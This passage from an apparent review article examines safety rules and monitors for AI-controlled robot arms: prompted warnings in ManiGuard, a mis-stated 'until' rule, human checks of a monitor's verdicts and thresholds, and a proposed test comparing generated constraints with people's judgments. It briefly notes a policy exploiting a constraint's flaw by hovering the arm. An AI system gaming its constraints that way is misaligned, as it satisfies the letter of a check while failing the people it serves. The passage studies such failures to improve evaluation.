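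Huang and colleagues also tried adding safety instructions to the prompt without retraining, which reduced task success much more than it reduced violations. A short warning cut GR00T's task success from 43.9% to 26.4% and the share of rollouts with a violation from 71.8% to 69.4%. A detailed list of rules cut task success to 6.9% and the share with a violation to 65.1%.

The project also shows how a sensible rule can be stated wrongly. The rule was that once the robot grasps an object, the grip must stay stable until release. An ordinary "until" requires the release to happen, so a robot that is still holding the object securely when the recording ends has broken the rule. A robot whose grip slips may satisfy it, because the software can mistake the fall for a release. The researchers therefore switched to a weak "until", which doesn't require a release, and added a second rule that every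 dropped object must have been deliberately released.

A person checked the resulting monitor's verdicts on human demonstrations, reviewing all 81 violations it had reported and 19 cases in which it had found a rule satisfied, and agreed with all 100. This is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms on demonstrations. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor rarely misses violations, since 19 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. The reviewer also saw the rule and the monitor's reasoning, so the review tested whether the monitor had applied the rule correctly, not whether the rule captured everything a person would object to.

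The researchers used the same verdicts to test the monitor's thresholds. The monitor tolerates forbidden contact for up to 20 frames, or one second. When the researchers doubled this limit, agreement with the reviewer fell to 75%, because the monitor missed violations that the reviewer had confirmed. Changing any of six other thresholds made no difference. Because most of the reviewed cases were violations, the researchers could use agreement to detect thresholds that were too lenient, but hardly ones that were too strict, so they also counted how many of 6,680 verdicts changed with each setting.

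### Judgement without motion

ManiGuard, OopsieVerse and SafeManip test robots against rules or damage models that their developers wrote. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) covers generated rules for robots and introduces the ASIMOV benchmark. ASIMOV uses text and images, without physical simulation or a real robot, and Peng and colleagues group it with benchmarks that test whether a model recognises hazards or makes plans that look safe.

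Such a test can reveal that a model doesn't know a condition, such as keeping water away from a laptop, but not whether an arm under that model's control follows the condition. In ManiGuard's stack tasks, for example, policies often broke the rule even when it was in their instructions.

### Comparing constraints with human verdicts

None of these benchmarks measures how often a robot that satisfies a generated or learned constraint has done what a person wanted. A direct test would check a set of rollouts against the constraint and ask people to judge the same rollouts. The judges would see the instruction and a video of each rollout, but not the constraint or whether the rollout satisfied it, so that they could object to problems the constraint doesn't cover.

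Suppose a model generates a constraint for the cup, and people judge 200 rollouts:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfied | 90 | 30 |
| Constraint violated | 20 | 60 |

The constraint matches people's judgments on 150 rollouts, or 75%. Most importantly, a quarter of the 120 rollouts that satisfy the constraint were not what people wanted. The constraint is also too strict in some cases, since the 20 rollouts in the bottom left violate it but were what people wanted.

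The researchers could then repair one part at a time to find the cause of the 30 unwanted rollouts. If correcting the object labels made the constraint reject 10 of them, those 10 were grounding errors. If adjusting the threshold then caught 8 more, and replacing the formula with an expert's caught another 7, the last 5 would involve conditions that the expert also left out. After each repair, the constraint would still have to accept the 90 acceptable rollouts, since a constraint that rejects everything would catch all 30 unwanted ones. Enforcement failures appear separately, as rollouts that violate a constraint the robot was supposed to obey.

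The choice of rollouts matters as much as the number. The set should include rollouts from the planner or policy that used the constraint, since other policies might never exploit its flaws as the hovering arm did. It should also include rollouts that narrowly meet or narrowly miss each threshold. Several people should judge each rollout, because their tolerances may differ.

Several studies include part of such a test. Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety conditions with a reference list, but not with people's judgments of the robot's motion. The ReKep experiments compared generated constraints with human-written ones, but scored both with a criterion that closely resembled the constraints. The SafeManip review used human judgments of recorded motion, but for rules that researchers had written.

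ROSETTA, which turns users' comments into reward code, came closer, since its users often preferred a policy other than the one that scored as most successful under its generated code. But users chose between policies rather than judging whether each rollout was acceptable, so their choices don't show how many of the measured successes were unwanted.
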